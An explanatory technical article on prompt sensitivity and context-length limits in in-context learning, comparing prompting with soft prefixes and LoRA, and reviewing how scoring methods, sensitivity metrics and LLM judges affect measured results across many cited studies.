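# Prompt sensitivity and context-length limits in in-context learning and prefix prompting for large language models

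## Adapting a frozen model through its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its prompt, all the input it receives before it answers. One way to adapt a general-purpose model to a particular job, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, is to change its weights through further training. Another is to keep the weights fixed and put instructions, worked examples or specially trained vectors in front of the text that needs an answer. In-context learning is when a model does a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged.

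Prompting a frozen model is attractive largely because it is fast. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) points out that a new prompt immediately produces a new classifier, and that one set of weights can serve many tasks. However, rewording a prompt or reordering its examples can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. Prompt length is also limited, and accuracy often falls well before a prompt reaches the limit.

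### Tokens, attention and the context window

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces, each with an entry in a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English-to-German translation. Given the tokens x₀ to xₙ₋₁, a language model outputs a probability for each vocabulary entry being the next token, written P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce a longer answer, software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

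Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which successive layers update. Attention is the operation by which the vector at one position takes in information from other positions. The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. It takes the dot product of a position's query with the keys of all positions, divides by the square root of the key's dimension, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors under those weights:

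Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Models that generate text add a causal mask. Before the scores become weights, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a prompt contains two worked examples, the first can affect how the model represents the second and everything after it, but the second cannot affect how it represents the first. Swapping them changes the computation from the first example onward, and Zhao and colleagues give this left-to-right processing as the reason the order of examples matters.

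The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both prompt and output. A prompt that fills the window leaves no room for an answer. Windows have grown many times larger since 2020, but longer windows require more memory and computation.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Until 2020, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training its weights further on labelled examples. Each task needed a new dataset, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the alternative of leaving the weights unchanged and presenting the task in the prompt, sometimes with demonstrations, which are example inputs with their answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens,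 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration, and with as many demonstrations as the window would hold, usually 10 to 100. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%, and the last figure beat the fine-tuned systems of the time. GPT-3 came close to fine-tuned systems on many other tests but stayed well behind on some. On Natural Questions, another factual question set, it reached 29.9%, against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model that also had no documents to consult.

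The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prefix | A description of the task, in the prompt | Nothing | All weights |
| Few-shot prompting | A handful of demonstrations, in the prompt | Nothing | All weights |
| Many-shot prompting | Hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, in the prompt | Nothing | All weights |
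| Soft prefix | Labelled examples for a training run | A short sequence of vectors placed before the input | All weights |
| Weight tuning, full | Labelled examples for a training run | All weights | Only the model's architecture |
| Weight tuning, LoRA | Labelled examples for a training run | Small added matrices | The original weights |

An instruction prefix is text placed before the query to instruct the model, where "query" means the input that needs an answer, not an attention query vector. A familiar example is the system prompt that a company puts before every user's message. Instructions take few tokens but can leave the form of the answer open. Brown and colleagues met this problem on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, because the bare passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without demonstrations,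 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several passages laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises. The comparison is not quite clean, since the condition without demonstrations also used a different layout, but it suggests that demonstrations partly convey the form of the answer.

Demonstrations cost space. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) writes the prompt as an instruction, k formatted demonstrations and a query, joined end to end, so that its length is roughly

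length(instruction) + length(query) + k × average length of a demonstration.

GPT-3's window fits about a hundred demonstrations of 20 tokens each, or about ten of 200 tokens each. Longer windows made many-shot prompting possible. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) tested contexts of up to 80,000 tokens and found that performance kept rising past 2,000 demonstrations. It approached and sometimes exceeded the performance of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

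A soft prefix also sits before the input, but it consists of trained vectors that don't correspond to words. The model normally gets each token's vector from a fixed table, which a soft prefix bypasses. To train the prefix, the developer runs labelled examples through the frozen model, computes how small changes in the prefix would affect the error, and adjusts only the prefix. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed such vectors at every layer and trained about 0.1% as many parameters as in full tuning. Their results were comparable to full tuning on turning data tables into sentences, but somewhat worse on summarising news articles, where prefix-tuning scored 35.05 and full tuning 37.25 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

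Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by training vectors at the input layer only. For a model with 11 billion weights, a prefix of five vectors comes to 20,480 numbers per task. With a model of that size, soft prefixes of the default length, 100 vectors, matched full weight tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, but they fell short with smaller models. Since the vectors need not match any word, they can produce internal states that ordinary text does not. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) experimented with small networks that predict coin flips and found that a soft prefix could outperform the best sequence of ordinary tokens of the same length. Training a soft prefix requires access to the model's internals, which customers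 of closed commercial models normally lack.

Tuning all of a model's weights produces a separate copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. After either kind of tuning, the prompt no longer needs to include examples, which leaves the context window free for the query.

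### One small prompt and the choices in it

The following prompt is for judging a very short film review. Zhao and colleagues used its two demonstrations and query; the instruction line was added here.

```
Decide whether each film review is Positive or Negative.

Input: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative

Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive

Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

Nearly everything in the prompt could be changed, starting with the wording. The instruction is a command, but it could be a question, a plain statement of the task, or a longer text that defines both labels. "Input" could be "Review". The template is the fixed wording and layout into which each example goes. Zhao and colleagues wrote more than a dozen templates for this task, including question-and-answer layouts, conversations and imitations of web pages.

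The prompt also contains separators, with a colon and a space between each field name and its content, a line break between fields, and a blank line between demonstrations. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the colon and space with a space or a tab, and the plain line break with a space or an indented new line. Spacing at the end of the prompt matters too. In many vocabularies the space before a word belongs to that word's token, so a stray space after the final "Sentiment:" can split the text in a way that was rare in the model's training data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used testing library and wrote *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, avoid this by moving any trailing space from the prompt into the answer.

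The prompt writer also chooses the label names. "Positive" and "Negative" could be "good" and "bad", the letters A and B, or numbers. With numbers, the writer must also decide whether high values mean positive or negative. In a five-point version of the task, Wang and colleagues used 5 for "very positive" in one prompt and "very negative" in another, and relabelled the demonstrations to match. Their study included four label formats, three separators, three ways of joining the fields and three grammatical moods, which alone would combine into 108 prompts for the same task. They varied each factor separately from a common baseline, which shows its own effect but not how the factors interact.

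The prompt writer also chooses which reviews to use as demonstrations, how many to include (here two), and how many to give each label (here one). Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, describe the construction in two steps. A template turns each labelled pair into text, and the prompt writer then joins the pieces in some order. Two demonstrations can be ordered in two ways, four in 24, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

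Finally, the query can come after the demonstrations, before them, or between two halves of them. Chat models use templates that divide the prompt into a system part, user messages and assistant replies, so demonstrations can go in the system part or the user's message. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) treats this placement as a separate variable. In later sections, we vary these choices one at a time.

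### Two ways to read off the answer

The prompt above ends where a label should follow, and there are two common ways to get one. The tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Positive" and "Negative" as continuations and choose the more probable label, or let the model generate text and extract the label with a parsing rule.

For the comparison of fixed options, Biderman and colleagues set out the calculation. The tester appends a candidate answer y to the prompt x, runs the model once, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

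log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. This tends to favour short options, because every extra token adds another negative term. Suppose one label is a single token with probability 0.2, and another is three tokens with probability 0.5 each. The short label wins, because its probability is 0.2 and the long label's is 0.125. Dividing each total by the number of tokens reverses the result, so the scoring rule can change the model's answer. Brown and colleagues used this per-token correction for most multiple-choice tasks. For three datasets they instead divided the option's probability by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", because that scored better on development data.

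Label probabilities can reveal a bias that the predicted label alone does not. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the review "Amazing." with "N/A", which has no sentiment, GPT-3 should have split its probability evenly between the labels. Instead, it gave 61.8% to "Positive", a bias that came from the prompt and the model's own tendencies.

Many commercial services do not disclose their models' output probabilities, so those models can only be scored on the text they generate. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of higher mathematics, therefore ranks options by probability for models with open weights and parses generated text for closed ones. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a test may be partly due to the difference in scoring method.

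Scoring generated text requires a rule for extracting the answer, and the choice of rule can change the measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the open model Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the same stored responses under three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37% correct, and taking only a number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up an intermediate step.

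The two methods can also disagree about what a model has answered. A chat model may begin with "The review is", in which case the first token carries no label and its probabilities are a poor guide to the verdict. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that such mismatches are especially common in models tuned on conversations or safety data, and that the text answer is more robust when the two diverge. Verma found that, on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, the same weights scored 77.20% when the answer was parsed from the text and 21.10% when the scorer looked for the answer letter at the first position after a chat template.

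### The two limits

Lester and colleagues described both limits in 2021, arguing that writing task descriptions is error-prone and that a prompt's effectiveness is limited by how much text fits into the model's input.

The first limit is that a prompt writer cannot count on two prompts with the same meaning to produce the same answer. This problem has persisted through several generations of models. Wang and colleagues tested ten models from seven providers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 film-review sentences. They reversed the numbering of the labels, reordered the demonstrations, or moved the demonstrations relative to the query. Under greedy decoding, each kind of change altered between 8.5% and 61.5% of predictions in every model. Some of this variation need not concern users who already accept some randomness. With random sampling, reversing the label numbering altered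 significantly more answers than rerunning the same prompt in six of the ten models, but not in the other four.

The second limit is length. Material that does not fit into the context window cannot influence the answer, so, as Li and Liang observed, in-context learning cannot make full use of a training set larger than the window. Models also may not use all the material that does fit. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 long-context models. The best models did well up to 64,000 tokens on tasks that only required finding the demonstration most similar to the query, but many models had already lost much of their accuracy at 16,000 tokens on tasks that required understanding all the demonstrations together.

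## How prompt sensitivity is measured, and how much the scoring adds

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs or scores change when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. To measure it, researchers write several templates for the same task, run the same questions through each one, and compare either the total scores or the answers to single questions. Comparing only totals can miss sensitivity, because many answers can change while the total stays the same. A scorer that overlooks correct answers under some templates will make a model seem more sensitive than it is.

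### Comparing total scores

The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst template. If A₁ to Aₙ are a model's accuracies under n templates, then

spread = max(A₁, …, Aₙ) − min(A₁, …, Aₙ)

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) applies this measure to templates that differ only in layout and requested answer format. The spread shows how much an unlucky choice of template could lower performance. However, it depends only on the best and worst templates, and adding more templates can widen it but never narrow it, so a spread over five templates is not comparable with one over 200.

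The standard deviation takes every template into account:

SD = √( Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² / n )

where Ā is the mean accuracy. Both measures describe one model at a time. Since people mostly use benchmarks to compare models, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, also check whether the ranking of K models holds from one template to the next. For any two templates they compute Spearman's rank correlation,

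ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

where dₖ is the difference between the ranks of model k under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The reported figure is the average of ρ over all pairs of templates.

Spearman's ρ is a coarse measure when few models are compared. Among four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. The result also depends on how far apart the models are in ability, because small changes in either score are enough to swap two models that are nearly equal.

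Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, use a related statistic, Kendall's W, which covers all templates at once:

W = 12 Σ (Rₖ − R̄)² / (n²(K³ − K))

Here Rₖ is the sum of the ranks that model k receives across the n templates, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every template ranks the models identically, and it approaches 0 as agreement among the rankings disappears.

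### Comparing answers to single questions

Suppose a model takes a test of four questions under three templates, with these results:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Template 2 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Template 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 50% |

Every template scores 50%, so the spread and the standard deviation are both zero, but the model doesn't answer any question consistently across templates. For example, it gets Q2 right with the first wording and wrong with the other two. The average doesn't show these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

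Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed their PromptSensiScore for this problem. For each question, they take every pair of templates and average the difference between the two results:

S = Σ |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2)

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a grade between 0 and 1 for open-ended tasks. PromptSensiScore is the mean of S over all questions. For right-or-wrong tasks, it is the probability that two randomly chosen templates give different results on a randomly chosen question. In the example, two of the three pairs differ on every question, so the score is 0.67, the highest possible with three templates.

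Zhuo and colleagues treat a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness, which is a fairly lenient standard. They used 12 templates, which make 66 pairs, so a question that goes wrong under just one template contributes 11/66, or about 0.17. A model could therefore stay below 0.1 with one deviating template on more than half of its questions. Liu and Chu (2026) still use the measure in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, with the same 12 templates. They also compare the log-probability of the correct answer between prompts, which can reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

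A simpler measure is the share of questions with the same result under every template. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which covers 50 open models and five templates, defines output consistency as the share with identical predictions. Comparing predictions also detects switches from one wrong answer to another, unlike measures based on correctness. In the four-question example, the share is zero. Like the spread, this measure depends on the number of templates, since an answer is more likely to change at least once when more templates are tested.

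Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, instead split the total variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions of their mean scores + average variance within a question across prompts

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second comes from the prompt. In the example, difficulty contributes 0.028 of the total 0.25, and the prompt contributes the other 0.222, or 89%. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on prompts with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar changes. The prompt accounted for roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A single change altered the ranking of the open models in 63% of cases.

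Romanou and colleagues point out that these shares are upper limits, because they ran each prompt once and random sampling can change an answer even if the prompt stays the same. Mehta ran each prompt five times and got more than one distinct answer in 42.3% of cases. A fair test therefore needs a baseline of repeated runs with an unchanged prompt, like the one Wang, Zhou and colleagues used for their film reviews.

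### Rankings under hundreds of paraphrases

Most benchmarks of the early 2020s came with one instruction template per task. Mizrahi and colleagues tested how much results depended on the template's wording, across 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. The main comparison covered 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the original instructions, and human checkers removed the faulty paraphrases. This left about 240 templates per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and about 175 per task for the reasoning tasks of BIG-bench Hard. The researchers ran each template on 100 questions.

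The rankings agreed poorly on the simple exercises, where Kendall's W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, and better on BIG-bench Hard, where it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. In 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced rankings that mostly contradicted each other. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Such pairs are extreme cases, since 175 templates form more than 15,000 pairs. Scores on 100 questions are also noisy. W avoids the problem of extreme pairs because it covers all the templates together.

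Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the right way to summarize a model's scores across templates depends on the purpose. A developer who will build one fixed template into a product should compare models by their best template, checked on fresh questions. A company presenting a new general-purpose model should report the average. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B both reached 74% with their best templates but averaged 17% and 15%.

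It is hard to tell how much of this came from the models and how much from the scoring. For the BIG-bench tasks, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference string exactly, and for LMENTRY they used the benchmark's own script. In one LMENTRY task, the model has to give a word that doesn't contain a certain letter. Nous-Hermes scored 4% on this task when the instruction ended in a full stop and 65% when it ended in a colon. Punctuation is unlikely to change whether a model can find such a word. The full stop may have led the model to answer in a form the script could not mark as correct, or to continue the text without answering. Accuracy figures alone don't show which happened.

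### Replacing strict scoring with a judge

Hua and colleagues studied this question in seven models. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were closed (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond). The others were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates. One multiple-choice template labelled the options A to D and prescribed a full sentence for the reply, while another numbered them 1 to 4 and ended with "Response:".

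The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared option probabilities on the multiple-choice tests and applied fixed rules to the answer text on NarrativeQA and MATH. The other method used a second language model as a judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and checked whether the reply matched the reference answer. All models used greedy decoding.

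On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The table gives the rank correlations for all six benchmarks and the results of a human check of a sample of answers.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates, human check |
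|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the four open models, NarrativeQA compares Llama 3.1 with the closed models, and the last two rows cover all seven. (For NarrativeQA under conventional scoring, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.)

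Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. Two further results support this conclusion. On MATH, where the conventional method already used software that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent forms, rankings were as stable with that method as with the judge. Older models' scores also varied less under the judge. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 while mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, which suggests that the conventional method missed many correct answers.

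The multiple-choice comparison, though, changes both how the models answer and how their answers are scored. Under the judge, the models write out an answer, whereas the probability method only compares the options offered to them. Verma's test showed that this switch in answer format can greatly change scores by itself. Hua and colleagues did not test the intermediate option of extracting the chosen letter from the text by rule. Their multiple-choice results therefore show that probability scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity, but not that a judge is necessary.

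The evidence on rankings is also more mixed than the ARC-Challenge result suggests. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation among the open models reached only 0.50 with the judge. Adding the three closed models raises it to 0.90, but it also makes the models easier to rank. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the closed models averaged 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%, so the closed models would normally take the top places whatever the template. A buyer choosing between similar models would face a task closer to ranking the open models alone.

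### What remains after better scoring

The human check is the best available test of whether the scoring artifact explains all of the measured prompt sensitivity. For each benchmark, the researchers sampled 50 questions and had three students mark one model's answers under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed with the LLM judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect), so the judge's marks were largely sound. But by the students' marks, correctness was identical across all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions, and for the other 27% it depended on the template.

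Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge resemble the four-question example. Its accuracy barely changed between templates, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but it answered 7 of the 50 sampled questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened with 24 of 50.

Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, and that reading has some support. Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, because a single deviation breaks it. Some of the variation on MATH may also come from the demonstrations, which differed between templates, and some on NarrativeQA may come from the marking, since the students agreed with one another less often there. Neither explanation fits GPQA Diamond, where every template presented the same question and options and the students largely agreed.

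The conclusion therefore applies more to average scores than to individual answers. Someone comparing average accuracy on a well-scored test can worry less about templates than the older literature suggests, but this is less true for someone who relies on the answer to a particular question, especially a hard one.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

An LLM judge also receives a prompt, and its verdict can depend on how that prompt is worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. The judges decided whether statements were accurate, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, and chose the better of two responses. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, and each judge also received the same wording twice. The measure is the difference

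Δ = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

so that a negative value is the cost of rewording beyond the judge's own inconsistency. The averages were −0.181 for coherence, −0.057 for factual accuracy, −0.045 for preference and −0.034 for relevance. In other words, rewording the instruction cost about 18 percentage points of agreement on coherence ratings. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the same coherence rating every time the wording stayed the same, but only 66.8% of the time when it changed.

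After Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the results for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 0.02, the smallest difference they considered meaningful in practice. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When they merged the ratings into high and low, the average effect shrank to −0.074.

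Subtracting a judge's own inconsistency can make an erratic judge look insensitive to rewording, because its agreement is already low and has little room to fall. One DeepSeek judge repeated its coherence rating in 63.0% of reruns and 62.8% of rewordings, a difference of almost zero despite its unstable ratings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any case where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

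The study includes no OpenAI models, and no independent reviewer confirmed that the paired instructions require the same judgement. The lack of review deserves some weight because the researchers had withdrawn an earlier version whose faults included a template that reversed the meaning of yes and no.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the task. Setting the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so a preference for whichever came first may account for part of the inconsistency. In a smaller test with ten questions, rewording the judging prompt changed the majority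 verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The responses were deliberately close in quality, and some of those five changes could be due to chance.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that minor changes to the prompt for judging AI agents' tool calls can shift the alignment score by one to five points. Its example is removing an instruction to award full marks by default, which changes the prompt's meaning as well as its wording.

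None of this overturns the findings of Hua and colleagues. Their judge had the easier task of matching a reply to a reference answer. Its instructions also stayed the same across each benchmark's templates, so the wording of the judge's prompt cannot explain differences between those templates. Results on ARC-Challenge were also almost unchanged when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge. The risk is greater when a judge grades quality on a scale without a reference answer, as in many tests of writing and conversation. Studies of prompt sensitivity that use this kind of grading should vary the judge's prompt as well as the model's.

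### When a program reads the answer

Calling format failures an artifact makes sense if a person reads the reply, because someone who asks for a letter and gets "The answer is the second option" has what they need. But a program that expects the letter may reject the reply or stop working, and then the failure is real even though the model chose correctly.

Mehta's study measures how often this happens across four models, seven question-answering benchmarks and five kinds of template, for a total of 140,000 replies. Mehta computes the spread in accuracy and the spread in parseability, the share of replies from which the scoring program could extract an answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an average accuracy spread of 0.763 and a parseability spread of 0.969. When the template required an answer in JSON, a structured data format, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with the marker that opens a code block.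 Of all its replies to that template, 2.8% were parseable and 0.7% counted as correct. Qwen-2.5-72B almost always produced a parseable reply, with a parseability spread of 0.003 and an accuracy spread of 0.024.

Parseability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 across all combinations of model, benchmark and template, so format failures explain much of the sensitivity in this study. The size of the effect is partly due to the set-up, because Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for the template that asks for reasoning before the answer. A small addition to the program could also remove a code-block marker before reading the JSON.

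Scoring problems vary widely between models, and some are easy to repair. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching rules failed to find an answer in 97.6% of replies to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, from the EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion weights, but in 0.0% from the one with 9 billion. Recent large models still give replies that automatic scoring handles badly. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistic puzzles, the scoring program compared answers with the reference by position, so a missing line could cause correct answers after it to be marked wrong. Light clean-up of the replies raised the score of GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0 and that of Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1.

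Clean-up can fix an answer in the wrong format, but it cannot recover one from an empty reply. Mehta recommends constrained decoding for programs that need a strict format. In this method, software blocks any token that would break the format. The study did not test how much this helps. Constrained decoding can guarantee that a program can read the answer, but the answer itself may still change with the prompt.

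## Why wording and formatting change the answer

Better scoring removes part of the measured prompt sensitivity, but some answers still change when only the prompt's form changes. Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) give a small example in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*. They tested ArcheType, a system that uses a language model to label table columns, on a column containing the entry "on-schedule". It answered "Status Type" when the instruction was "Select the option which best describes the input", and "Date" when it was "Pick the column's label". The layouts also differed slightly, as only the first prompt had field names in capitals. ArcheType gave the same answer whenever it received the same prompt, so random sampling cannot explain the change.

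### How large the effect is

The best-known figure comes from FormatSpread, a method that Sclar, Choi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It varies only superficial features of a prompt, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and measures the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats (described in Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). The largest gap, which was not typical, was 76 percentage points, and it came from open models that are now several generations old.

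Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They kept the questions and demonstrations fixed and varied only the character separating the demonstrations, trying the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst characters on three multiple-choice tests of academic subjects (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

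| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The effect depends heavily on the test. The same 30 characters changed Qwen2.5's score by 23.5 points on MMLU but by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive, since the larger Llama model's scores varied more than the smaller one's on CommonsenseQA.

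Two features of the set-up may have widened these gaps. Su and colleagues scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the options, which Hua and colleagues found exaggerates sensitivity. Their configuration also removed the space that normally separates the final "Answer:" from the answer, giving the model an unusual sequence of tokens.

The scoring explanation fits GPT-4o less well, because Su and colleagues had to score its generated text. With 28 of the 30 characters, its MMLU accuracy was between 61.0% and 78.6%, with the at sign highest. Accuracy was only 48.9% with a colon and 33.0% with a question mark. These two low scores may partly reflect scoring too, because the researchers had already replaced one extraction rule that misread GPT-4o's replies, and they do not show the replies behind these scores.

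Su and colleagues conclude that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but their full results support a weaker claim. When the three smaller models all use the same character, Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5 always comes first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 can lead only if its competitors use a different, less favourable character. A company could still mislead buyers this way, but testing every model with the same format would prevent it.

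In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions themselves rather than template elements such as the separator. For lexical changes, a Llama model with 70 billion weights replaced words with synonyms. For syntactic changes, a grammar parser identified the parts of each sentence and the possible transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. The Llama model then carried out one of these transformations, keeping the words. They ran 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the original and rewritten versions without demonstrations.

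Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 percentage points on average, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. The gap between the two effects was smaller on SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages. Synonyms lowered a measure of word overlap with the correct answer by 3.38 points, and structural changes lowered it by 2.72. On AMEGA, a set of open clinical questions marked out of 50, synonyms lowered scores by 1.25 points and structural changes by 0.54.

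Kostić and colleagues read this as evidence that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. That may be right, but the synonym condition does not always preserve meaning. In one of their examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory by its established name might also hesitate over the new version. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but they do not describe any human check that it did. The 1.64-point drop from changing sentence structure is therefore a better estimate of how much a pure change of form lowers scores on MMLU.

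Scores can also drop a lot without changing how models rank. On MMLU, most of the 23 models lost similar amounts, so their order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure. The order changed more on SQuAD and AMEGA, where τ was between 0.87 and 0.93. Larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on the other two tests. The MMLU result is partly due to the smallest models having little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as guessing among four options.

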